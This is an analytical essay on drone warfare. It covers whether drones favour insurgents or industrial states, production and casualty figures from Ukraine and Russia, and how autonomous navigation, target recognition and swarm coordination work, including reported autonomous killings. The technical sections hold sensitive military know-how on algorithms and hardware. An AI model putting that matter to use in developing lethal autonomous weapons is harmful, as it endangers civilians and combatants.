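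In allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, Cannon, of Khalifa University, says his research with Rossiter found that large drones rarely bring victory in sub-Saharan Africa, partly for practical reasons. The TB2's range of about 300 kilometres covers little of the Sahel or Ethiopia, dust and cloud can block its cameras' view, and crews make mistakes. In 2023 a Nigerian drone killed about 85 civilians after someone entered the wrong grid reference. Cannon thinks drones suit irregular wars better than wars against massed troops, while Kurtz and colleagues say nearly the opposite. The Ethiopian road example supports Kurtz and colleagues, because the rebels were easiest to hit when they fought like a regular army.

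*Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises*, by Parens, Plichta and Faulkner for the Modern War Institute, reports that drone strikes in Africa rose from 31 in 2020 to 484 in 2024 without deciding any of the long-running wars. This does not by itself show that drones are ineffective, because governments buy and use them where they are already in trouble. Sudan and the Sahel had 84 per cent of the strikes in 2024, and they would probably have been among the most violent places on the continent even without drones.

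People who expect drones to help insurgents can accept nearly all of this evidence, because it shows the limits of governments' large drones, not of rebels' small ones. Cannon himself expects governments' advantage to narrow as armed groups adopt drones. Parens, Plichta and Faulkner report that in February 2025 the jihadist group JNIM used FPV drones to drop home-made explosives on army positions in Burkina Faso.

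### The claim that drones prolong civil wars

A related claim is that drones matter most because they make wars last longer. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) gives several reasons. Cheap drones make a rebel group harder to crush, so the government can't win quickly. They also give foreign states a cheap, low-risk way to intervene, which tends to prolong civil wars. When both sides can watch the ground and hit whatever moves, attacks fail and the front settles into stalemate. Drones can also make a government less willing to negotiate, and Schwartz, Chin and Bartos think this may have happened in Ethiopia. By their figures, 91 non-state groups launched a drone attack in 2023, compared with six in 2018.

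Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa*, from mid-2026, makes much the same argument about Sudan, Yemen and Libya. Libya only partly fits the argument. Turkish drones and air defences saved the weaker side and kept either side from winning the country, but they also helped to end the siege of Tripoli within months.

If the claim is right, wars in which both sides have drones should last longer than similar wars in which they don't, and fronts should move less once drones arrive. Several recent wars did not follow this pattern. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh lasted 44 days. In eastern Congo, M23 rebels captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025 with help from Rwandan drone strikes. In Ethiopia, the Tigrayan leader asked for a ceasefire after his forces retreated, so drones may have made one side more willing to negotiate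 and the other less willing.

Schwartz and colleagues mention the first two of these cases and accept that drones can bring quick victories when one side has few drones, weak air defences or poor defensive tactics. That would limit the claim to wars between sides that are fairly evenly matched in the air. This narrower claim is more believable, but it predicts longer wars only where rebels can keep getting drones, as they have in Myanmar.

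It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Schwartz and colleagues say that drones have prolonged the war in Ukraine and brought back trench fighting. Rogers and Hutto say that the stalemate led both armies to use so many drones. The timing gives Rogers and Hutto some support, because President Zelenskyy promised a million drones in December 2023, after that year's counteroffensive had failed. Long civil wars may also lead to more drone use, since foreign backers have more time to send drones and rebels have more time to learn to build them.

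The statistical study with the clearest design is by Anouk Rigterink, and Rogers and Hutto summarise it. It compared what happened after American drone strikes in Pakistan that hit with what happened after strikes that missed. Whether a missile hits is partly luck, so the misses give a rough idea of what would have happened without a successful strike. There were more terrorist attacks in the six months after a hit than after a miss. This is good evidence that killing people with large drones can backfire, but the study doesn't measure how long a war lasts or who wins it.

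Neither Rigterink's study nor any of the case studies isolates the effect of small drones on how civil wars end. Doing so would take better data. For example, Kurtz and colleagues' strike counts for Sudan come from ACLED, a project that records political violence worldwide, and don't separate large drones from small ones.

The sceptics' claim that drones prolong wars can also support the view that drones help the weak. If, as Mack argues, insurgents beat an outside power by lasting until it goes home, a weapon that only keeps them fighting can still change who wins. Rogers and Hutto give the example of the Houthis, who launched more than 350 drone strikes during Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen. The Saudis agreed to a truce in 2022 and restored relations with Iran the next year, reportedly in return for a promise that the attacks would stop. But the Houthis had also fired about a thousand rockets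 and missiles, and their long-range drones depended on Iranian parts and designs. The case is therefore much better evidence of what a rebel movement with state backing can do to a foreign power than of what a group with shop-bought quadcopters could do to its own government.

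## The view that cheap drones favour large industrial states

The Houthis depended on Iran for their long-range drones because they could assemble them but couldn't make all the parts. Some analysts expect this kind of dependence to decide who gains most from drones. Armies have to keep replacing drones, which usually fly only once, so the advantage should go to whoever can make millions of them year after year. On this view, guerrillas can do real harm with drones, but a state with drone factories gains far more from them.

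### Precise mass

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, coined the term "precise mass" for uncrewed weapons that are accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. For a long time armies could have accuracy or large numbers, but not both. In the Second World War they dropped huge numbers of bombs, and less than 20 per cent fell within 1,000 feet of the target. The United States later built weapons that rarely missed but cost so much that it bought relatively few.

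*Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains why other countries took so long to catch up with the United States in precision strike. A precise attack required expensive equipment to find the target, carry the weapon and guide it, as well as people trained to make the equipment work together. Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on eight technologies, including satellites and submarines, and found that the United States had kept a large lead since at least the late 1980s. Commercial satellites, better manufacturing and the spread of know-how have since put basic precision strike within reach of Iran and even the Houthis.

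Cheap, accurate drones can help the weak as much as the strong. Those who think they favour industrial states argue that once everybody can hit what they aim at, the advantage depends on how many drones each side has and how fast it can replace them. In *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says the war in Ukraine has become "a battle of manufacturing as much as a battle of tactics".

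Horowitz and Schwartz don't expect cheap weapons to replace expensive ones. Submarines and stealth aircraft should survive, because accurate drones, even in huge numbers, are useless against a target nobody can find. They recommend buying both kinds of weapon, so that cheap drones can overwhelm the defences while a stealthy aircraft destroys the main target. Few states and no armed groups can afford to do this.

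### How much numbers are worth

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) tries to calculate the value of quantity using Lanchester's square law, a First World War model of attrition in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of their number. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the main example, in which 300 excellent robotic fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 cheaper ones. The cheaper force wins with roughly 300 aircraft left, because its strength is 950², or about 900,000, compared with 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the better force.

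Germany's Me 262 jet also had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and the RAND team think that is about the most any side can expect against a capable enemy. Three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have cancelled it out. Fielding that many aircraft used to be expensive, but a robotic fighter needs no ejection seat or trained pilot and can sit in storage for years. The team estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 better aircraft cost as much as a J-20, the winning robotic force would cost about a third less than the losing one.

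The result depends heavily on squaring the number of aircraft, which assumes that they can all fight at once. If they meet in a series of duels, or arrive a few at a time, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. The side with cheaper aircraft would then need more than 2,700 of them, at nearly twice the cost of the 300. Colonel Pavlenko's remark that Russian drones no longer arrive together after 200 kilometres suggests that real mass attacks often lose part of the benefit of fighting all at once.

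The aircraft in this example are also jets, so the calculation has little bearing on FPV drones. The same report's discussion of sensor data is more encouraging for weak forces. No amount of computing power can guarantee that data from many sensors will be combined in time, so a side with cheap decoys and fake radio traffic can keep a much richer opponent uncertain. Insurgents who hide among civilians already benefit from a similar uncertainty.

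American planners nevertheless want drones in large numbers. Benitez (2026) reports in *From Slogan to Standard* that the US Air Force adopted the phrase "affordable mass" in 2023 for its plan to buy many cheaper, partly autonomous aircraft, and that the Pentagon is now asking for $54 billion for autonomous drone warfare. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces.

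### Production in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. That forecast looked low by July 2026, when President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reported an estimate of 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone.

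These totals mix production capacity, actual output and deliveries to troops. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the defense ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, but that deliveries had risen only about 3.7 times.

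The 2025 figures for FPV drones fall from production to delivery to use. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, puts production at 4.5 million. The defence minister said that the armed forces would receive 3 million, according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*. Molloy puts use at an average of more than 200,000 a month, which comes to about 2.5 million over the year. That is still a very large number, but only slightly more than half of production.

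There is less information on Russian production. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Feldstein, had seen estimates for Russia similar to the 4 million or more he quoted for Ukraine. Peterson's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* cites a Ukrainian intelligence official who said Russia can make about 5,000 long-range Geran drones a month. The Geran is Russia's version of the Shahed. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August, or 9,000 a month, and planned to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The models differ in size and warhead, so these figures don't prove that Ukraine is ahead, but it is clearly not far behind a much bigger country.

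Ukraine's drone production counts against the claim that drones favour large states. Horowitz and Schwartz rank Ukraine's economy 57th in the world, while the United States, which has the largest, makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted by Euromaidan Press. Ukraine had an old arms industry to convert, foreign money and a desperate need for drones. The evidence fits the narrower claim that drones favour states that can organise mass production and get the parts, neither of which most armed groups can do.

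### Who counts the casualties

Estimates of the share of casualties that drones cause range from 60 to 96 per cent. The highest comes from Ukraine's military command, which claimed 35,351 Russian casualties in March 2026 and attributed 96 per cent of them to tactical drones (Peterson). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September that drones account for more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Strikes are a different measure from casualties, because a strike can hit a truck or miss altogether.

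Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to drones, and Bateman and Feldstein use an estimate of 70 per cent for the war as a whole. The National Security and Defense Council's figure of 60 per cent covers only Russian losses to FPV drones, so it excludes drones that drop bombs. Molloy also attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment losses to drones. War Room's much lower figure for vehicles counts only those that FPV drones destroyed, whereas Molloy includes damaged equipment and every kind of tactical drone.

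Most of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials and describe Russian losses. Drones also film what they hit, unlike mines and shells, so drone casualties are easier to confirm and their reported share is probably somewhat inflated. The error would have to be very large for the true share to be below half.

### The gap between armies and armed groups

Records of armed groups' drone use are patchy, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures from the American think tank CSIS for Mexican cartels. The cartels made only 5 drone attacks in 2020, but 107 the next year and 233 the year after that. In 2023 they had already made 260 by the end of June.

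| Who | What | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Drones made per year, as of July 2026 | 10 million | President Zelenskyy, in Struck-Feshchenko |
| Ukraine | Drones used in 2025 | Over 200,000 a month | Molloy |
| Russia | Gerans made in 2026 | About 5,000 a month | Ukrainian intelligence official, in Peterson |
| Russia | One-way attack drones launched on the night of 23 March 2026 | 948 | Peterson |
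| Houthis | Drone strikes during the whole Saudi war in Yemen | Over 350 | Rogers and Hutto |
| Mexican cartels | Drone attacks in the first half of 2023 | 260 | CSIS, in Kempkey and colleagues |

The cartels' 260 attacks come to about 43 a month, and Ukraine's monthly drone use in 2025 was more than 4,000 times that. An attack can involve several drones, many attacks go unrecorded, and the cartels have probably grown more active since 2023. But even if their real use were ten times the recorded figure, Ukraine would still have used several hundred times as many drones. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* quotes Fedorov's claim that drones had struck more than 800,000 verified Russian targets in roughly the first half of 2026, far more than armed groups are known to have struck.

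### Power over parts

A country that assembles millions of drones may still depend on other countries for the parts. An FPV quadcopter has four motors, so building 8 million quadcopters takes 32 million motors, plus batteries, cameras and circuit boards. A few countries make most of these parts, above all China, which also dominates the consumer drone market through DJI. Ukrainian manufacturers have been replacing Chinese products with their own, such as a substitute for DJI's Mavic that they call the Shmavik, and Molloy treats this as a matter of sovereignty. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), mass-producing autonomous drones would require non-Chinese components that don't yet exist.

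This gives China power that doesn't depend on its army. It can influence a war between two of its customers by selling more freely to one of them. In a war with China, the United States would be fighting the country that makes many of the parts the American drone industry needs, which is a serious problem for the hopes of Osburg and colleagues.

Dependence on parts is less of a problem for insurgents. A buyer of 32 million motors can't hide the purchase and has few alternatives, but a group that wants a few hundred drones can buy them in small lots. Whether export controls can stop such purchases is a separate question. Dependence on parts is therefore stronger evidence that drones favour manufacturing states over other states than that they favour states over armed groups.

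### Control of the air

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Disruption* (2026) argues that cheap drones make air forces more important. It calls drones "airpower in another form" and reasons that stopping air attacks matters more when almost anybody can launch them, including a side without an air force. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so the conclusion is unsurprising, but the logic is sound.

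The effect on aircraft is less clear. In the Iran war, Iranian missiles and drones damaged aircraft, radars and command posts in six Gulf countries despite American air superiority. Part of the difficulty, as Peterson explains, is that stealth fighters can't protect soldiers from small drones at treetop height. He thinks armies now have to control this low airspace as well as the sky above it. Ukraine tries to do so with interceptor drones, and Zelenskyy said in March that it could make about 2,000 a day. So control of the air now also depends partly on mass production, which again favours states capable of it.

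Feldstein says that drones can produce a defensive stalemate between well-matched armies, but that most wars are unequal. His example of a war in which only one side controls the air is Gaza, where he says Israel combined drones with software that produced lists of targets ten times faster than before. Bateman replied that Israel could probably have levelled Gaza without drones. That seems right, so Gaza is better evidence that drones don't save the weaker side than that they were decisive for Israel.

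### Why armed groups may not need mass

The main reply is that armed groups don't have to match a state's numbers. Like earlier guerrillas, they can choose when and where to attack, and they only need to make the other side unwilling to keep fighting. Ukraine's 200,000 drones a month were spread over a front of about a thousand kilometres, or roughly seven drones per kilometre per day. An armed group that flies ten drones at one outpost in a day is therefore attacking it more heavily than Ukraine attacked an average kilometre of front in 2025, though the group can't do this everywhere or every day.

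Small numbers of drones can also do damage that far exceeds their cost. Horowitz and Schwartz say that the Houthis' attacks on shipping in the Red Sea cost merchant companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. In 2025 Ukraine hit Russian bombers at their bases with just over a hundred hidden drones. The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial compares Iran's strategy to that of North Vietnam, which fought the kind of war Mack described.

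These are not examples of the weakest groups, since Iran and Ukraine are states and the Houthis have a state's backing. The strategy, like Mack's account, applies mainly to wars against outside powers. The reply does establish that a gap of several thousand to one in drone numbers doesn't produce a similar gap in results. Raiding takes far fewer drones than holding a long front.

The two positions lead to different predictions about irregular wars. If mass is decisive, a group's results should grow with its supply of drones, and a group with only a few hundred should cause little more than occasional damage. If when and where drones are used matters more, a few dozen attacks should be enough to make an army abandon outposts or stop using roads. Researchers could compare outposts a group attacked with drones to similar ones it attacked with mortars, and check which the army still held a year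 later.

The war in Ukraine can't settle the question, because both sides have large numbers of drones. A better test would be a war in which a government used small drones in the quantities seen in Ukraine against insurgents who had only a few hundred. If its soldiers could then travel the roads and hold villages they had lost, that would be strong evidence that cheap drones favour large industrial states. If the insurgents could still drive the soldiers back into the towns, the number of drones a country can make would matter much less in irregular wars than it does at the front in Ukraine.

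## How autonomous drones work and what they have done in combat

The number of drones a force can use depends on more than factory output, because an ordinary FPV drone needs a trained pilot and a working video link until it hits. People who expect cheap drones to favour guerrillas assume that autonomy will remove both needs. That would require software to locate the drone, recognise objects in its camera image and, if several drones fly together, divide the work between them. These are separate problems, and a drone can handle one well and another very badly.

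### Finding a position without satellites

Most drones navigate by GPS or a similar satellite system. The receiver times signals from several satellites and calculates its position from the delays. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a fairly low-power transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

One fallback is inertial navigation. Sensors measure the drone's acceleration, and a computer adds up the measurements to estimate how far it has flown. Small errors grow quickly because an error in acceleration builds up into an error in speed, which builds up into an error in position. A constant acceleration error *b* puts the position off by ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

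A camera works better, because software can follow features on the ground from one frame to the next and work out how the drone has moved. The error then grows roughly with distance, so an error of 1 per cent puts the drone 100 metres off after 10 kilometres. To remove the error, the drone has to recognise a place, usually by comparing the view below with stored images of the terrain. This works badly over water or fresh snow, in fog, and wherever the images are out of date.

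Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia has been developing autonomous guidance since 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites. The systems run on cheap hobby computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. An armed group could afford this hardware but would find it harder to get the software and terrain images and to carry out test flights.

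### Recognising a target

After the pilot selects a patch of the image, terminal guidance only has to find that patch in each new frame, without having to identify whether it shows a tank or a haystack.

To select targets autonomously, a drone needs software that can tell them from other objects. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures until it can give each object in view a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. The drone attacks if the score passes a threshold that someone set beforehand. With a lower threshold, the drone finds more real targets but also mistakes more other objects for targets.

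The share of a detector's targets that are false depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. Suppose a detector spots 90 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In a district with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will pick out about 9 trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets will be wrong. Near a front line that most civilians have left, with 10 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, it will still find about 9 trucks and will usually pick out no civilian vehicles.

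This gives insurgents an advantage that the argument about pilots and radio links leaves out. Guerrillas live among civilians, but few civilians live near a remote outpost, so the same imperfect software is more useful for attacking the outpost than for hunting the guerrillas. The advantage disappears if the insurgents attack police in a town, and it doesn't extend to surveillance, where false alerts do less harm.

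Detectors also fail when a scene differs from their training images. In June 2026, drones competing in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to develop autonomous swarms, had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area, but the human commanders rejected these targets. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, quotes an official who thought the software had reverted to earlier training, in which it learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Pilots also misidentify targets, but their mistakes vary from pilot to pilot, while every drone running the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

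### Coordinating a group

The usual starting point for group flight comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, showed how to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each bird. Every simulated bird looks only at its neighbours and follows three rules. It steers away from neighbours that are too close (separation), matches their average velocity (alignment) and steers toward their average position (cohesion). In a simple version, each bird updates its velocity *v* many times a second:

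*new v* = *v* + *aS* + *bA* + *cC*

*S* is the push away from close neighbours. *A* is the neighbours' average velocity minus the bird's own, and *C* is the neighbours' average position minus the bird's own. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each rule counts. If *a* is too small, the birds collide, and if *c* is too small, the flock drifts apart.

These rules keep a group together but don't tell it where to go. For that, engineers often use consensus, in which each drone repeatedly moves its own value part of the way toward its neighbours' values:

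*new x* = *x* + *e* × (sum of each neighbour's value minus *x*)

Suppose three drones in a row start with headings of 10, 20 and 60 degrees, the end drones can communicate only with the middle one, and *e* is one third. After one exchange the headings are about 13, 30 and 47 degrees, and after two they are about 19, 30 and 41. They keep converging on 30 degrees, the average of the original three, although the end drones never communicate directly with each other and no drone is in charge. One weakness of the method is that a faulty drone that keeps broadcasting 60 degrees and never adjusts will eventually pull the others to 60.

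Sharing out tasks needs something else, because the drones should end up doing different things. One common method is an auction. Suppose drones A, B and C have to search three areas, and each knows how many minutes it needs to reach them:

| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Drone C | 6 | 7 | 5 |

If the shortest flight always wins, A takes North and C takes South, which leaves B with the 8-minute flight to Middle. The total is 15 minutes. The drones do better if each bids the time it would lose by taking its second choice. A would lose 2 minutes by flying to Middle instead of North, while B would lose 5, so B wins North. C, the only bidder for South, goes there, and A goes to Middle. The total is 12 minutes, the lowest possible, and the last drone reaches its area after 5 minutes instead of 8.

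If jamming stops A from receiving B's bid, both fly to North and no drone searches Middle. If B crashes on the way and the other drones don't detect it, North goes unsearched. Dividing the areas before take-off would avoid the need for radio, but then the drones couldn't adjust to losses. Two drones whose position estimates are each 50 metres off may also report one truck as two.

A group that coordinates in flight still depends on radio, though it replaces the long link to a pilot with many short links between drones. Short links are harder to jam from far away, but the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten drones to 435 with thirty. This is one reason designers usually follow Reynolds and have each drone coordinate only with its neighbours.

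### Experiments with groups

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, flew 30 quadcopters outdoors as one flock without a central controller. They had extended the flocking rules to handle walls and obstacles and tuned the settings in simulation with a program that imitates natural selection. Each drone got its position from satellites and shared it with its neighbours by radio.

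*Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes ten palm-sized drones that flew through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning. They used onboard cameras to track their own movement and avoid the stems. Each drone planned its own path and broadcast it to the others by radio so that they wouldn't collide.

Newer work tries to remove the radio as well. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiny quadcopters that circled a small ground vehicle and guarded it against a fourth. The guards exchanged no messages. Each one used the relative positions of the vehicle and the other guards, and when the attacker came close, they surrounded it and closed in. The guards estimated the vehicle's position to within about 3.5 centimetres.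 They should have stayed 120 degrees apart while circling the vehicle, but the gaps ranged from 60 to 180 degrees. They never collided.

The small quadcopters couldn't carry sensors, so a motion-capture system in the test area measured their relative positions, and the researchers added artificial noise. They also assumed that every drone could see in all directions with nothing in the way. The vehicle's top speed was 0.36 metres per second, slower than walking pace. The experiment shows that the coordination method can work if each drone can see the others well. In a real war, a large part of the problem is equipping a small, cheap drone with sensors that can do this in smoke or at dusk.

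The groups shrank from 30 drones to 10 to 3 as the researchers took away satellites and then radio. Silveria and colleagues used only three guards because they lacked space, so the decline doesn't establish a general rule. Still, the large flocks people see in videos often rely on satellite or radio signals that an enemy would try to jam.

Large groups of drones behave differently from small ones, and simulations are the cheapest way to study the difference. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, ran almost ten million simulated searches with groups of 4 to 20 underwater vehicles, some of which broke down or were lost to a threat. If a vehicle disappeared before sharing its results, the area it had covered counted as unsearched. In one illustration, losses cut the coverage of a group that shared no information to 66 per cent, while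 a group that shared information rearranged its search to fill the gap.

Clark and colleagues found that coverage depended on a single number, which works as the group's effective size. With communication, it is

(*N* − 1) × *VR* / (*λA*)

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *V* their speed, *R* their sensor range, *λ* the rate of losses and *A* the area. Doubling the loss rate therefore does as much harm as doubling the area. Without communication the formula has *N* in place of *N* − 1, but the same effective size gives much lower coverage. The simulation assumed that information reached the whole group instantly, so it probably flatters the groups that communicate.

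They also simulated battles between two swarms. Forty defenders lost to forty attackers with identical weapons because the attackers flew around the defenders and the defenders didn't dodge. Doubling the number of attackers doubled the number of defenders needed to stop them, while doubling the attackers' rate of fire increased the number needed by only about half. The Lanchester law that RAND used for its robotic fighters gives an increase of about 40 per cent for the same change in rate of fire, so the two methods give roughly similar estimates of the value of numbers relative to quality.

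Clark and colleagues' least intuitive result was a sharp threshold. If the defenders' weapons had less than a certain range, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times larger, although the weapon formulas contained no sudden break. Clark and colleagues stress that these laws describe their models and must be checked separately against real hardware. But if real swarms have similar thresholds, a successful test with five drones is weak evidence of how fifty will perform.

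### Why trials can mislead

In a 2026 demonstration on a farm in Maryland, one operator from Auterion, which makes software and onboard computers for drones, launched five quadcopters that flew in a V. Using the lead drone's camera feed, the operator marked five points on an old British tank and pressed a button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges in place of explosives. InternetUA reports that in January other Auterion drones had destroyed three inflatable tanks with real explosives at a National Guard base in Florida, the company's first live swarm strike in the United States.

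In Maryland, a person chose the tank and the part of it that each drone should hit. The demonstration therefore combined group flight with five cases of terminal guidance, which is useful but less autonomous than a swarm that finds its own targets. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target in another trial, but it relied on a map that a person had drawn.

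The tank stood in a field under a clear sky, but an enemy would park its tanks under trees, cover them with nets, surround them with decoys and move them as soon as anyone saw a drone. Soldiers who learn what a detector looks for can also change how their equipment looks, so the software may work less well after its first success. Armies and companies also decide which trials the public hears about. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that no single company could yet do everything Swarm Forge requires, and that it was still difficult to give combat drones enough computing power. Someone from another competing company said that getting the radio links right could be tricky.

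Combat also makes it harder to learn from failure. In a test hall, engineers know where every drone was and can repeat the flight. When a drone with no radio link disappears over enemy lines, its makers may never learn whether it got lost, attacked a decoy or hit a tree.

### Terminal guidance and groups with one operator

Terminal guidance has the strongest combat record of any form of autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine use it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes it as the only large-scale use of machine vision up to that point. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) had reported in January that drones on both sides sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own.

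Nobody has published a reliable total of autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones with its technology have made 6,000, and a spokesman for the Ukrainian armed forces would not comment. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones in an average month in 2025, so 6,000 is about 3 per cent of one month's use. Auterion is only one supplier, so the real total must be higher, but autonomous strikes, though routine, still appear to be a minority of drone strikes.

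Meier also says that hundreds of the strikes used automatic target recognition, in which software helps identify the target. A human commander checks each target before the drone attacks. InternetUA notes that Auterion's drones operate individually in Ukraine, so the five-drone attack in Maryland went beyond how the company's drones were being used in the war.

Terminal guidance removes the need for a radio link only at the end of the flight, where jamming is often heaviest and hills or buildings block the signal. This makes the pilot's hardest task easier, but the pilot still has to fly the drone to the area and find something worth attacking.

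Some software, such as Swarmer's, lets one person handle several drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a similar system that a Ukrainian assault battalion uses to carry cargo. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS to an area the operator has marked on a map. The operator can switch between drones with a click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The battalion doubled its deliveries in a month.

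The ministry's claim that these drones are invulnerable to electronic warfare is too strong, because by its own account they rely on secure communications to navigate. The final minutes of manual control also limit what the system could do in an attack. If a flight lasts 20 minutes and the operator flies the last 4, one person can handle about five drones that arrive one after another, which is enough for resupply. Saturating a defence requires the drones to arrive together, and the operator can still fly only one at a time. Without automatic terminal guidance as well, group control reduces the number of pilots needed but doesn't make a mass attack much easier.

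### Drones that choose their own targets

An early claim of autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts listed the Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter among the weapons used against Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces the year before, and described it as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone. The drones supported the internationally recognised government, which Turkey backed, so even if the claim is true, it isn't a case of rebels using autonomous drones.

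A more direct claim became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut in 2024. He said they then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they were to find and attack anything in a set area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying the drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

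The missing video weakens the evidence as well as raising an ethical problem. The inspection could show that soldiers were dead, but it could hardly show how a drone had chosen them, or whether something else on a very busy part of the front had killed them first. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants Ukraine to drop its ban on fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. But he was admitting to something that Ukraine's rules now prohibit, at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, which makes a sales motive seem less likely.

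Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't. The article calls the ten drones a small swarm, but no public account describes them sharing information, so they may have operated independently. If every reported target took only one drone, about seven of the ten hit nothing that the inspection found. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) says it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots. One academic concluded that the test must have shown the value of keeping people involved, since Ukraine apparently did it only once, but Ukraine's ban on such attacks could explain that equally well.

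Articles from before June 2026 couldn't have taken the test into account, so they aren't evidence against it, though they often say that no fully autonomous drone has killed anyone in this war.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better because investigators could take the drones apart. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya-type drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian experts found no antenna in the wreckage, but found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code showing that the drone had been trained to attack propane tanks, among other targets. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones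 from the same series of attacks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it was to pick the exact object to hit. That meets the usual definition of autonomous target selection, but the drone had much less freedom than the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, which could attack anything in their area. It also seems to have missed, since it crashed into a wall and exploded on its way to the station. The case is strong evidence that Russia is trying out such drones on a city, but it does little to show that they work.

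The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals, according to Meduza. This doesn't show that they were a swarm, because six silent aircraft on similar preset routes would look much the same. Nobody has reported any sign that they coordinated by camera, though they could in principle have done so, as the guard drones in Silveria's experiment did. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine is running its own tests of self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea. By August there were no reports of deaths from them.

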